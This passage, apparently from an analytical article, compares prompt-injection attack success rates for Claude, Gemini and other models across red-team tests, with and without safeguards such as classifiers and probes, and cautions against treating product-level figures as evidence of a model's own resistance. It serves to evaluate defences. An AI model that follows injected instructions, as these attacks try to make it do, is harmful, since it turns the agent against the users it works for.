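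The closest result for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Kurakin and colleagues, whose swarm broke 34% of scenarios within 320 queries, with Google's surrounding defences switched off. Those attacks adapted to the model, while Gray Swan's were fixed and allowed at most 15 attempts. The two sets of figures therefore can't show whether Argon or Opus 5 is harder to hijack, and neither test was about web browsing.

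### Training or safeguards?

Anthropic's earlier browser tests separate the model from its surroundings fairly well. Anthropic used a Best-of-N attacker, which tries many versions of an attack, and allowed it 100 attempts per environment. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered:

| Model | Model alone | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
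| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut every model's rate by at least 80%, whereas the earlier ones had made little difference. Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made no difference to the model's own resistance. (Opus 4.8's later rate of 31.5% doesn't mean that the models then got worse, because the attacks and environments were different.)

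In the newer test, auto mode cut the attack success rates of four models to zero or nearly zero, from between 0.93% and 31.5% on their own. A product's final attack success rate can therefore be almost no guide to how well its model learned to resist attacks. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 looked equally safe in auto mode, but an attacker who got past the safeguards would have found Mythos 5 much easier to attack.

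Anthropic also didn't report browser results for the probes and the classifier separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed to auto mode's effect. In its computer-use tests, the probes alone helped much less than auto mode did in the browser. They lowered the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the attacker broke 8 of 14 scenarios with the probes and 7 without them. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of computer-use cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The classifier may therefore account for much of auto mode's effect in the browser, but differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

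Even the rate for a model alone combines the effects of any training against injections, general training in following instructions, and the model's ability to recognise that a request makes no sense. To isolate the effect of training against injections, a developer would have to compare two versions of the same model that differ only in that training, as the academic studies of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign did.

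The Gray Swan benchmark scores for OpenAI's and Google's models reflect both the models' training and any safeguards the companies' public services apply. A company that builds its own travel agent on one of these models may get the training without the safeguards. It can't assume that auto mode's near-zero rates apply to its product, and Anthropic's results without safeguards are probably a closer guide.
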